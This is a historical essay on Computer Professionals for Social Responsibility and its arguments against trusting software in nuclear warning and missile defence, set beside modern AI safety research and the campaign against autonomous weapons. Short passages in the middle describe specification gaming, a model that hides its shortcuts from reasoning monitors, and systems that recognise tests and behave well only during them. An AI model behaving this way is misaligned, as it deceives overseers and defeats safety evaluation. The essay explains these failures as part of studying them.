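# Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and its legacy for AI safety, autonomous weapons and tech-worker protest

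## What was Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility?

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an American organisation of computer scientists who opposed handing military decisions, above all nuclear ones, to computers. It grew out of discussions that began in Palo Alto, California, in 1981. It incorporated in 1983 and dissolved in May 2013, according to Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records* (2019). Its members focused mainly on weapons through most of the 1980s. Around 1990 they shifted their focus to privacy and civil liberties online, and CPSR's best-known offshoots date from this later period.

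### A message at Xerox PARC

Severo Ornstein, the engineer who started CPSR, had spent much of his career on military-funded work. He worked early on SAGE, a computer network for American air defence, and later at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman on the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded forerunner of the internet. He left the firm for Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1976 because the work was "getting more and more military", as he said in an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2016). At PARC, researchers could do computer science without pressure to apply for money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as Finn and DuPont (2020) explain in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*. Their history of CPSR's first decade draws on the organisation's archives and on interviews with seven of its leading members.

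People at PARC did not usually discuss politics at work. But Ronald Reagan's election as president and the sabre-rattling in Washington and Moscow scared Ornstein enough that he sent a message round the laboratory's internal network, asking whether colleagues were worried about nuclear war. Some said they were, while others replied that he had no business raising such things at work, or that the country had to be strong. Those who agreed with him formed a discussion group with computer scientists from nearby Stanford University. Stanford Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025) dates this to October 1981. The group chose a name the following summer.

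Laura Gould, Ornstein's wife, worked on computers in education in another PARC group. The couple had meant to retire to Europe but stayed to run CPSR because there was nobody else to do it. Brian Cantwell Smith became the first president and circulated its founding statement. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, co-directed the Palo Alto chapter and often led the members' arguments over whether to object on moral or technical grounds. Terry Winograd came from Stanford and had belonged to an earlier anti-war group, Computer People for Peace. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote on computing and nuclear war.

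### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Ornstein's first worry was the politicians, whom he still called "the idiots in Washington" three decades later. CPSR also raised public concerns about machines, warning in a 1982 advertisement for the *San Jose Mercury News* that computer failure or human error could start a nuclear war by accident. Newspaper readers already knew of examples of such failures and errors.

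In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and at the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute from telephoning President Carter when an aide called to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

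According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got through to the live warning display. Press reports blamed a technician for loading a training tape by mistake, and that account persisted although it is not quite accurate. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Not knowing how the test data had reached the real screens was worse than having loaded the wrong tape, which a labelling rule could address.

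*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, traced the false alarms of June 1980 to a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent its command posts filler messages to show that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip, which was in the equipment that assembled the messages, began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random, and differently for each command post.

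At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. When his staff called NORAD, the people there had no sign of a launch, but they couldn't see what their own system was transmitting. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, which was in a 46-cent chip. The fault recurred, and the crews started their engines again.

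The failure in June 1980 did not come very close to disaster. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had judged the data false within minutes, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the posts were receiving different ones. Nobody convened the conference that would have brought in the president. Auditors at GAO, the congressional watchdog, gave a more worried account in 1985, testifying that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". They blamed lax test procedures as well as the chip, and put the cost of the remedies at over $16 million. GAO had already traced wider problems with the warning computers to fragmented management and to standard military machines that did not meet NORAD's needs.

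The senators' verdict seems right for June, though it did not cover the November alarm, which went further. But people caught the error because they had a few minutes and a second set of instruments to check. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, and that "human safeguards" would catch it. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thought this too hopeful. Officers might have been jumpier if the error had come during a political crisis or on the day of a Soviet missile test.

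### Star Wars and Strategic Computing

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars. It aimed to build an automatic defence that would shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. CPSR's speakers described it as "an armed early warning system" that would respond instantly, leaving nobody time to ring NORAD and check for a false alarm like the one caused by the 46-cent chip. A dedicated Pentagon office ran SDI, which cost about $22 billion over eight years. Estimates at the time for the whole scheme ran from $400 billion to $800 billion. CPSR mainly objected that nobody could trust the software SDI needed, because it was so large and could not be tested under real conditions.

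DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative also began in 1983, and has been confused with SDI ever since because of its similar name. It paid for research on artificial intelligence and on the computers to run it, from circuits up to software. It cost about $1 billion over ten years, a small fraction of the spending on SDI. DARPA initially proposed three military applications: a vehicle that could drive itself, a "pilot's associate" and a system to help manage a naval battle around an aircraft carrier. According to Finn and DuPont, DARPA's managers included these to satisfy the generals and to justify the programme to Congress. The programme was popular with computer scientists, including some at PARC. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published a critique of it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984.

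CPSR's founders were first concerned with nuclear war and turned to AI when DARPA proposed building it into weapons. CPSR's notice of dissolution, the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, wrongly presents the group as a protest against military AI from the start. It dates CPSR's launch to 1981 and gives its purpose as questioning the computerisation of war through Strategic Computing and, soon afterwards, SDI. Neither programme existed until 1983, when the group had already been meeting for more than a year and had a name, a president and a founding statement.

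### How CPSR worked

The founders modeled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members spoke as doctors in opposing nuclear war. CPSR's members would draw on their expertise in computing in the same way. They read military planning documents and published what they found in a quarterly newsletter, reports and academic journals. They trained volunteers to give talks and took a slide show around the country. They also sold copies of the papers that David Parnas, a software engineer, wrote when he resigned from an SDI advisory panel. When CPSR registered as a non-profit, it adopted guidelines that required its work to be educational and barred members from lobbying for particular bills.

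Activism in CPSR carried some professional risk. The military was the dominant funder of American computer science, and some members lost opportunities because of their activism. The organisers of one major computing conference refused CPSR a booth. PARC's managers did not support the activity, but they made no threats over it. Most members had secure white-collar jobs.

CPSR also copied the physicians' network of local chapters. Ornstein came to think this was a mistake because computer researchers, unlike doctors, were clustered around Palo Alto and Boston, and he could not think who would run a chapter in Montana. Still, the organisation grew. In 1985 it hired its first executive director, Gary Chapman, a former Special Forces medic who wanted the government to fund computer research through the civilian National Science Foundation instead of the Pentagon. Membership peaked in 1988-89,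 when CPSR had 21 chapters and about 3,100 dues-paying members.

### The turn to civil liberties

The Berlin Wall came down in November 1989 as the Cold War was ending. Ornstein recalled that the threat of nuclear war stopped feeling immediate, and he thought this was the main reason for CPSR's decline. Early foundation grants had also run out, and Eric Roberts, then the secretary, called 1989 the worst fiscal crisis since CPSR's founding. By 1991 membership had fallen to 2,100. When Chapman left, CPSR could not afford to replace him immediately.

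In 1990 a new organisation with different interests, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), rescued CPSR with $275,000, the largest single donation in CPSR's history. Mitch Kapor, who had made a fortune from the Lotus spreadsheet, had founded EFF with the programmer John Gilmore and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, to defend civil liberties online. EFF reserved the money for work on that subject.

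CPSR had some record on computers and civil liberties, almost by accident. In the mid-1980s, Chapman and Ornstein had wanted more variety in the newsletter, and good articles on the subject kept arriving. In 1988, a CPSR report helped persuade the FBI to drop a plan to use its crime database to track the movements of people, including some it had not charged with anything. But few members had worked on such questions. After the gift, one issue of the newsletter carried EFF's mission statement, a long essay by Barlow and almost nothing on CPSR's old subjects.

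Several founders objected. Before a leadership retreat in February 1991, Winograd wrote that lawyers were now doing most of the civil liberties work, and that their legal and social arguments had little to do with what he knew as a computer scientist. He suggested splitting CPSR in two. Ornstein could not see how the members' expertise qualified them to comment on most of these problems. Suchman remarked that people had been using "drift" and "development" interchangeably to describe CPSR's course. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the programme on reliability and risk, and thought it was wrong to assume that world events had made military computing uninteresting.

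They had a point, because a programmer who says that a missile defence will contain fatal bugs knows something the public does not, but has less of an advantage on the Fourth Amendment. But the new work got results. Marc Rotenberg ran a Washington office that lobbied officials directly and often successfully. In 1991 CPSR launched the Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference, which ran until 2015. That year it also received a $5,000 grant to organise the first meeting of Privacy International, now a well-known British charity. In 1994 it set up the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) with another non-profit, and Rotenberg took charge of it.

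None of this rebuilt the membership. EFF's money had run out by 1993-94, and by 1995 CPSR had 1,800 members. It spread abroad, with branches in at least 30 countries according to Stanford Libraries, but dwindled for most of its last two decades. When the Public Sphere Project announced CPSR's end, it partly blamed the general decline of membership organisations, and added that the computerisation of war had continued even though people had stopped discussing it.

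### Why the military arguments faded

Finn and DuPont argue that CPSR's members changed their idea of what a responsible computer professional does. The early members were outsiders in their own field who used technical knowledge to argue for less computing, at some personal sacrifice. The later CPSR was a lobby with allies in the industry, and it often argued for more computing. Finn and DuPont describe this as a move from "substantivism", the view that a technology carries its own values and shapes the society that adopts it, to "instrumentalism", the view that technology is a tool people can design for good ends. An instrumentalist can demand a better database or stronger encryption, but will find it harder to argue that a certain machine should not exist at all, as CPSR had argued about SDI.

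There is much truth in this account, but Ornstein's is simpler and explains much of the same evidence. In his account, the danger receded, the grants stopped, and the one large donor wanted something else. The first account also draws on interviews with people from the early and middle years, several of whom had opposed the change when it happened. The two accounts agree on the outcome. The privacy work passed to organisations with staff and budgets, such as EPIC, while the case against military computing was left mostly to individuals such as Chapman, who kept lecturing and writing on computers and war until he died in 2010.

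That makes it easy to overstate or understate CPSR's influence. Someone who finds its old arguments in a current debate may assume they were handed down, but people facing similar machines can reach similar conclusions on their own. A claim of direct lineage needs evidence of a link: a person who took part in both, an organisation that connects them, or a citation. EPIC clearly meets this standard, since CPSR helped to found it and a CPSR employee ran it. A resemblance without such a link may be instructive, but it doesn't prove influence. Finn and DuPont compare CPSR with the recent protests by Google employees, and the resemblance is real, but showing that CPSR influenced those protests would require evidence of a link.

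## Did CPSR's case against trusting software anticipate AI safety research?

David Parnas did not object to weapons research as such. He had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and he sat on the panel that advised the SDI office on computing for "battle management". On 28 June 1985 he resigned from the panel and submitted eight short essays on why nobody could trust the software SDI needed. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) avoided politics and stressed that he had never before objected to defence work. That made him a useful ally for CPSR, though he did not share all its views.

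### Why software is not like a bridge

Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and trust it under the loads in between, because a small change in load makes a small change in how far the deck bends. Parnas called such systems analog. Software is different because one changed digit can send a program down a different path. In June 1980, for example, NORAD's filler messages looked like an attack because a few zeros had turned into 2s.

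Before computers, engineers could deal with this by testing a digital device in every possible state. Computer hardware has far too many states for that, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, which its makers can test one at a time. Software has even more states and little repetition. Parnas thought this difference would "not disappear with improved technology". Mathematical logic might one day do for software what continuous mathematics does for bridges, but he had not seen it work on real systems.

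Parnas argued that any large program comes to work through trial and error, much of it after the program is in use. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. SDI would not allow this, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would end before anyone could correct a mistake. The enemy would also choose the missiles and decoys, and might destroy part of the computer network, so the programmers couldn't write a specification (a statement of what the system should do) that deserved much trust. Parnas wrote of a mathematical proof that the software was correct, "I do not know what such a proof would mean if I had it."

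### The case for the defence

John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research, drafted a reply within weeks. In his notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he named both Parnas and CPSR and objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a draft letter dated 31 July, McCarthy (1985) recommended proving parts of the software correct, with a computer checking the proofs, and simulating battles more stressful than a real one.

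He also cited AT&T's telephone switching program, which ran to 50 million lines, against an official estimate of 6 to 10 million for SDI, and had worked from the moment the company turned it on. According to the notes, nobody had ever tested it end to end. A missile defence, according to the same notes, need not be perfect to deter an attack. McCarthy thought the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help a political cause.

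McCarthy was right that no such law exists, and Parnas had not proved one. The telephone example is weaker, because nobody was trying to defeat the telephone system. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a guide to teaching the controversy to computing students, compared SDI with five other complex systems, including a space shuttle and a nuclear power plant. Only SDI had all six of the guide's listed complications, among them an intelligent adversary who also controls the starting conditions. Telephone switching had to respond in real time and was partly distributed, but it had none of the others.

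McCarthy also conceded in his notes that SDI's requirements were "completely undetermined", and concluded that the critics could not know the software was impossible. Parnas started from much the same fact and concluded that nobody could know the software would work. Both conclusions can be true, but Parnas's matters more for a system meant to stop a nuclear attack.

CPSR sponsored a debate on the question at MIT in 1985. Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum faced Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who had both stayed on the SDI panel, which Cohen chaired. Seitz argued that the software would be manageable if it were organized as a hierarchy of modules that engineers could build and test separately. When Cohen offered the space shuttle as an example of large software that worked, Parnas replied that NASA could delay a launch up to the last second, whereas the president could not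 call Moscow to postpone a war. Bowyer summarized the exchange as "We can't test it" against "We can build it", and judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas's argument.

The two sides had also picked different sentences from Reagan's speech. Parnas judged SDI by the promise of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", while Seitz emphasised the more modest aim of beginning to eliminate the threat. McCarthy's point about deterrence is strong if the modest aim is the right one. But in *Star Wars Software*, a response to Parnas and another critic, Cohen and Seitz (1986) declined to argue about deterrence because their panel's report covered technical and management questions, and they said proposing national policy was not their job.

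Parnas's argument also depended more on the size of the threat than he acknowledged. By 2002 American planners were planning to defend against a few missiles instead of tens of thousands. Bowyer found that most people then thought a working defence might be possible, because engineers could give it far more capacity than it needed.

### Smith's gap between model and world

Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, made a more general argument that applies to software of any size. He prepared it for a physicians' congress on nuclear war that opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) challenged program verification, the mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification.

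Designers begin with a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world the program will deal with. A traffic light with metal detectors under the road relies on a model in which traffic contains a certain amount of metal, so cyclists, whose bikes contain less, are left waiting at red lights. Designers then write a specification and a program, both in the model's terms. The specification states what should happen, for instance that a milk van should visit every shop by the shortest route. The program gives the steps, such as driving four blocks north, turning right and stopping at the grocer's. A proof of correctness shows that following the program will satisfy the specification.

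The proof therefore shows that the program agrees with the specification within the model they share, but not that the model fits the world. Smith thought computer scientists should call this agreement "relative consistency", and that calling it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

His main example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles. The radar was picking up echoes from the rising moon. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. A proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, because the designers had not thought of the moon and would have left it out of the specification too. A program that treated the echoes as missiles could still have satisfied that specification.

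Simulation has the same weakness, because programmers build the simulated battle from the same model. Smith had raised objections to both of McCarthy's remedies a month before McCarthy drafted them.

A specification can be wrong even in arithmetic, which depends little on the outside world. Suppose a programmer wants to factor a number C, specifies that the program must return A and B such that A × B = C, and proves that it does. The programmer enters 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may equal 1 and proves the revised program correct. It may now return −1 and −14, whose product is also 14. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 would give 2 and 7, but would leave the program with no answer for 13.

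Some of Smith's claims were too sweeping. Ladkin (1996) pointed out in *Limiting Program Verification* that simplifying the world need not distort it. A person who counts five oranges in a bowl ignores a great deal about them, but there really are five. An arithmetic chip can be proved to do what mathematics requires, as long as the hardware works. Ladkin also saw no inherent reason why very large programs could not be verified. But he agreed that requirements are the weak point, and that a proof does not in general guarantee that a program does what people intended.

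### Specification gaming

AI researchers now call a similar failure specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, which might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. This could happen even if the robot's code had no bugs.

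An attempt to correct an AI model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its developers read its written reasoning, see that it plans to take shortcuts, and penalise it whenever it mentions one. The model might avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or it might keep taking them and only stop mentioning them. The second outcome would correspond to the 1 and 14 in Smith's example, except that it would also hide the evidence that the model was still taking shortcuts.

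### Guaranteed safe AI

The closest modern counterpart to Smith's analysis comes from people who want to use proof to make AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that advanced AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. A world model would describe mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification would set out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would certify that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. These are Smith's model, specification and proof under slightly different names. McCarthy had pictured something similar, noting that verification would need a program simulating the environment and interacting with the program under test.

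The proposal addresses Smith's objection that the world may be too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that minimum is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

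The arithmetic is sound, but it depends entirely on the value of ε, which no one can determine by proof. The designers at Thule would have had to estimate the chance that they had forgotten something like the moon.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may be true, but it doesn't give people a model they can read and trust. Their remaining, better answer is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a written world model at least lets people challenge them. Smith had similarly granted that attempting a proof uncovers many mistakes, because it forces programmers to spell out their model.

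A co-author's later reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be enough for a safety guarantee. Engineers can also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a cautious backup when events depart from the model. Smith also valued feedback from the world, but he noted that it helps only those who can recover from small mistakes. Recovery may be possible for a self-driving car but impossible for a system that launches missiles.

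Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, was unconvinced. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. His example was a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans before making it. Biologists don't yet know what much of the human genome does, so they could hardly write the model.

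In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson complained that engineers had understood such limits for decades, while leading advocates of proof in AI safety mostly dismissed them. This is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who discuss the limits at length. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that the hard part remains. Moving it into a document that outsiders can inspect is useful, though "guaranteed" is a strong word for the result.

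### When proof becomes cheap

McCarthy's optimism about proving programs correct has held up much better than Parnas's doubts. In 1985 Parnas had seen no proof of a program as long as 500 lines, and he distrusted long proofs that only their author had read. A computer can now check every step, and AI can write the proof. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, praised a successful effort to verify the entire US aircraft collision-avoidance system. Dalrymple and colleagues think that machine learning could make such proofs substantially easier to produce. But even a small trained AI model contains a few billion numbers, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

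Proof works best in mathematics, which Smith had singled out as the easy case. A theorem is about abstract objects, so there is hardly any gap between the model and its subject. Making proofs easier to produce should also remove many ordinary bugs from software that people now only test. But the designers at Thule had not accounted for the moon, and a proof would not have revealed that omission. If anything, the specification now deserves more of the scrutiny, because a proof checker does not check whether it is right.

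### Tests that the system may recognise

Parnas's worry about testing has also returned in a different form. Anyone who tests an AI system assumes that the test resembles real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if a system can detect features found only in tests and behave well only when it detects them.

Tests can miss failures even when a system does not try to deceive its testers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers evaluated ChatGPT in great detail over several months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

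A system that could recognise tests would be even harder to judge. A good result might mean that it was safe, or only that it had recognised the test, and more tests of the same kind would not show which was true.

The comparison with SDI is imperfect because nobody could stage a nuclear war to test a missile defence, whereas people use AI models every day and developers can learn from the failures. Parnas said software becomes reliable in this way. Developers still face the problem he described in rare and catastrophic situations, which they can only simulate, and a capable model may detect the simulation.

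### What CPSR did not foresee

CPSR feared brittle, hand-written programs. In Smith's account, a program follows its instructions exactly, and the danger is that they rest on a poor model of the world. Modern AI systems are trained, and their developers do not write out their behaviour. Alignment researchers therefore also worry that a system may learn a different aim from the one its developers specified, even if the specification was right, and pursue that aim very competently. Smith's scheme of program, specification, model and world has no obvious place for this failure.

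It also changes what engineers can do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that ordinary software safety methods are not enough for AI, because they rely on a control structure that people have explicitly programmed. Parnas came closest to this problem when he criticised the AI of his day. Its programmers added a rule whenever they found a case the existing rules missed, and ended up with programs whose behaviour they could barely predict. But people had still written those rules, and his remedy was better engineering of the same kind.

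The later researchers' citations suggest that they did not get any of this from CPSR. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the field's founding papers, lists 170 references but cites neither Smith nor Parnas. It does cite McCarthy, for a 1969 paper on the philosophy of AI. Dalrymple and colleagues don't cite Smith or Parnas either, although their scheme closely follows Smith's.

They do cite a 2012 book by Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, among several overviews of safety engineering. Leveson wrote in a later column that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and the blogger egdaylight presented this as the same message as Smith's paper. Smith's point may have reached AI safety through safety engineering, but without a citation or a person to connect them, the shared conclusion doesn't establish direct influence.

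## How do CPSR's arguments against automated war compare with those against autonomous weapons?

CPSR made its case against automated war in its criticism of the Strategic Computing Initiative. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman followed their 1984 article with an assessment in the February 1985 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American computing society. The magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted it a few months later. They objected to relying on AI for critical decisions in war, though they accepted that it was powerful and did not oppose military projects as such.

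### What DARPA wanted to build

The programme's founding document, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a pilot's associate to help Air Force crews who had more data than they could take in. The Navy would get a battle management system to forecast events, propose courses of action and explain the reasons for them. For the longer term, DARPA's planners envisioned "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could scout and attack over long distances. These come close to what are now called autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

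DARPA had a serious case. It wanted American forces to hold their own against larger ones, and existing computers were too rigid to help much once an enemy did something new. Its planners gave the example of a radar that tracked aircraft automatically in a recent war. The other side owned the same radar and found a way to beat it. Four aircraft approached in a group and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept tracking around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was simple, but nobody in the field could make it. It took several days for programmers at home to recreate the problem and write new software, and for the software to be flown out.

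DARPA concluded that it needed machines that could adapt. It also wanted to relieve crews who had to make complex decisions very quickly amid noise, vibration and violent manoeuvres. And it thought a stronger defence would make a major war less likely.

### Why faster war invites more automation

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman started from three trends. Weapons were growing more powerful, so mistakes did more harm. Planning was moving further from execution in time and distance, so commanders depended on large, indirect systems to carry out their orders. Battles were also speeding up, which left less time to catch a miscalculation before it spread. As a result, two nations faced each other with forces that could destroy both in less than an hour.

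DARPA's planners accepted much of this. As the critics restated the planners' reasoning, faster battles push armies to rely on computers, but computers can't handle surprises, so armies have to fall back on people. People can't cope with the complexity without computers, so armies need better computers. The critics replied that computers had helped make war so fast and complex. If each side automates to keep up with the other, both have less time to think and more reason to automate again.

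The better computers would also need common sense. Someone giving a friend directions to their house doesn't mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because the friend will know what to do about them. The critics doubted that programmers could give a machine instructions for everything that might matter, because nobody can list it all in advance. The expert systems of the time, which applied rules taken from human specialists, lacked "the common sense of even a small child". They might react strangely to any event their designers had not anticipated, and war produces many such events. In the false alarms described earlier, people always had enough time to step in.

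The critics wrote that in the worst cases there might be no way to decide reliably, "with computers or with humans". If so, neither a better computer nor an officer with a veto would solve the problem. The only remedy left would be to avoid such situations, which is a matter for politics.

They illustrated the danger with a Senate hearing that the *Los Angeles Times* had reported in April 1984. Officials explained that lasers in space would have to hit Soviet missiles so soon after launch that the White House might have no time to decide, and a computer might have to do it. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from the *Star Wars* films, for president. He asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision. "I certainly haven't," said George Keyworth, the president's science adviser. Senator Joe Biden suggested that the president might make a mistake. Robert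 Cooper, the director of DARPA, answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him, and said, "I don't want you running this program."

Cooper's answer was alarming, but he was discussing missile defence, which was not one of the three Strategic Computing projects. The assessment linked the two more closely than DARPA's plan did. DARPA's planners mentioned missile defence as an extreme case that would probably need "almost complete reliance" on automation, but they did not propose to build it. They also expected intelligent machines to leave people freer "to define objectives and to render judgments". DARPA had written that leaders would keep using computers for routine tasks but would "often" have to rely solely on people when surprised. The critics left out the routine tasks and the "often" when they quoted this, which helped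 their case. But the ambition they criticised was real, since DARPA looked forward in the same plan to machines that worked "with complete autonomy".

The projects fell well short of the plan. A test vehicle near Denver could follow a road, slowly at first, but shadows and changing light confused it, and DARPA had dropped it by the end of the decade. The pilot's associate did not get beyond demonstrations. The naval project did better, producing an expert system that helped staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii plan around ships that were out of action. CPSR was right about the AI of the 1980s, but these systems were aids for people who stayed in charge, so they did not test its warning about machines that make decisions themselves.

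### From CPSR to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Suchman directly links CPSR to the present campaign against autonomous weapons. She was a founding member of CPSR and sat on its board from 1982 to 1990, according to *Lucy Suchman*, a profile by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC is a group of academics and other experts who want limits on military robots. She spoke as a member of ICRAC at a UN meeting on weapons in April 2016. ICRAC now lists her as a vice-chair but not as a co-founder, though it lists three of her colleagues in the leadership as co-founders.

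ICRAC in turn helped to start the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. In a statement at the UN, ICRAC (2025) called itself a co-founding member. A list of women experts by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) could be misread as calling Suchman herself a co-founder. Human Rights Watch dates the campaign's launch to April 2013, a month before CPSR dissolved.

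The connection between CPSR and the campaign is real but weak, since it runs through one person, Suchman, who joined a group that others had started. It doesn't show that the campaign as a whole took its arguments from CPSR. The connection to Suchman's own arguments is much stronger. In the interview *AI and National Security* (Hendrix, 2021), she said her interest in the subject began with organising CPSR and that she had followed it ever since.

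### Hitting a target and choosing one

Suchman gave that interview just after an American commission on AI and national security, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had published its final report. The commission warned that AI would cut the time for decisions "from minutes to seconds" and recommended more investment in AI. Suchman called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because automation speeds up war and people then give the speed as a reason for more automation. She wanted governments to agree to slow war down, so that people would have time for second thoughts. She also complained that the commission treated every weakness of AI as a reason to spend more on it. DARPA had done the same with the radar in 1983.

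This argument is almost the same as the one from 1985, and it has the same main difficulty. A country that slows down alone may lose, so an agreement to slow down has to bind its rivals too. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it hard to tell whether a drone waits for a person's approval before it fires, because a software update could change that overnight.

Suchman's other arguments were newer. She said officials talk about precision weapons as if hitting a target accurately were the same as identifying it correctly. A missile can hit exactly the house its operators chose and still kill the wrong people, and better guidance wouldn't prevent that. She said around 2% of the people killed in remote counter-terrorism operations were identified militants. That doesn't mean 98% were civilians, because the rest included people nobody had identified as well as known civilians. People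 chose those targets with the help of surveillance systems, so the strikes show how hard identification is, but not that people do it better than machines would.

Suchman explained the difficulty of telling combatants from civilians by comparing it with telling cats from dogs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs because people agree on which is which and can label as many pictures as it needs. But a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer, depending on what he is doing and why, and people who know all the facts may still disagree about what the law allows. More labelled pictures won't settle the question if the people labelling them disagree. Recommending films or products is easier, she noted, because fresh data keeps arriving and a bad recommendation harms nobody.

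Suchman's argument is strongest where fighters live among civilians, as in the counter-terrorism campaigns she had in mind. It is weaker when the target is a column of tanks, because "tank" is nearly as stable a category as "cat", although the crew might be trying to surrender. It is therefore a better argument for strict limits on machines that attack people than for a ban on all autonomous weapons. She also said in 2021 that "AI" was largely a marketing term for data analysis. That claim is less convincing now, but her point about categories doesn't depend on it.

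### Which objections are new

CPSR's assessment relied on arguments about reliability and speed, both of which today's campaigners still use. It largely lacks three other arguments that are now prominent.

One argument against autonomous weapons rests on the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Another concerns accountability. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, its commander may not have foreseen the attack and its programmers may never have heard of the place where it happened, so perhaps nobody can fairly be blamed. Tsongas came close to this argument when he asked who had told the president, but he was asking who would make the decision, and critics of automated war did not pursue the question of blame. The third argument, from human dignity, holds that a machine should not decide to kill a person,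 even if it always chooses correctly, because it cannot understand what it means to take a life.

Much of the difference comes from the weapons. CPSR feared a nuclear war that would kill fighters and civilians alike and might leave no courts to assign blame. Autonomous weapons may kill people one at a time, in wars that most of the world survives, so it matters a great deal who is killed and who answers for the deaths. CPSR's members also wanted to speak as experts in computing, which gave them no special authority on human dignity.

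Their choice had a drawback, because an objection based on reliability gets weaker as machines improve. Someone with no other objection ought to accept a machine that is reliable enough, though the objection from dignity would still apply to it.

### Could machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines might eventually behave better in battle than people do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It also doesn't panic or take revenge. Arkin proposed fitting such robots with an "ethical governor", software that would check planned attacks against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He did not say that existing robots could do this. His standard is the conduct of real soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities, so a machine could meet it while still being far from perfect.

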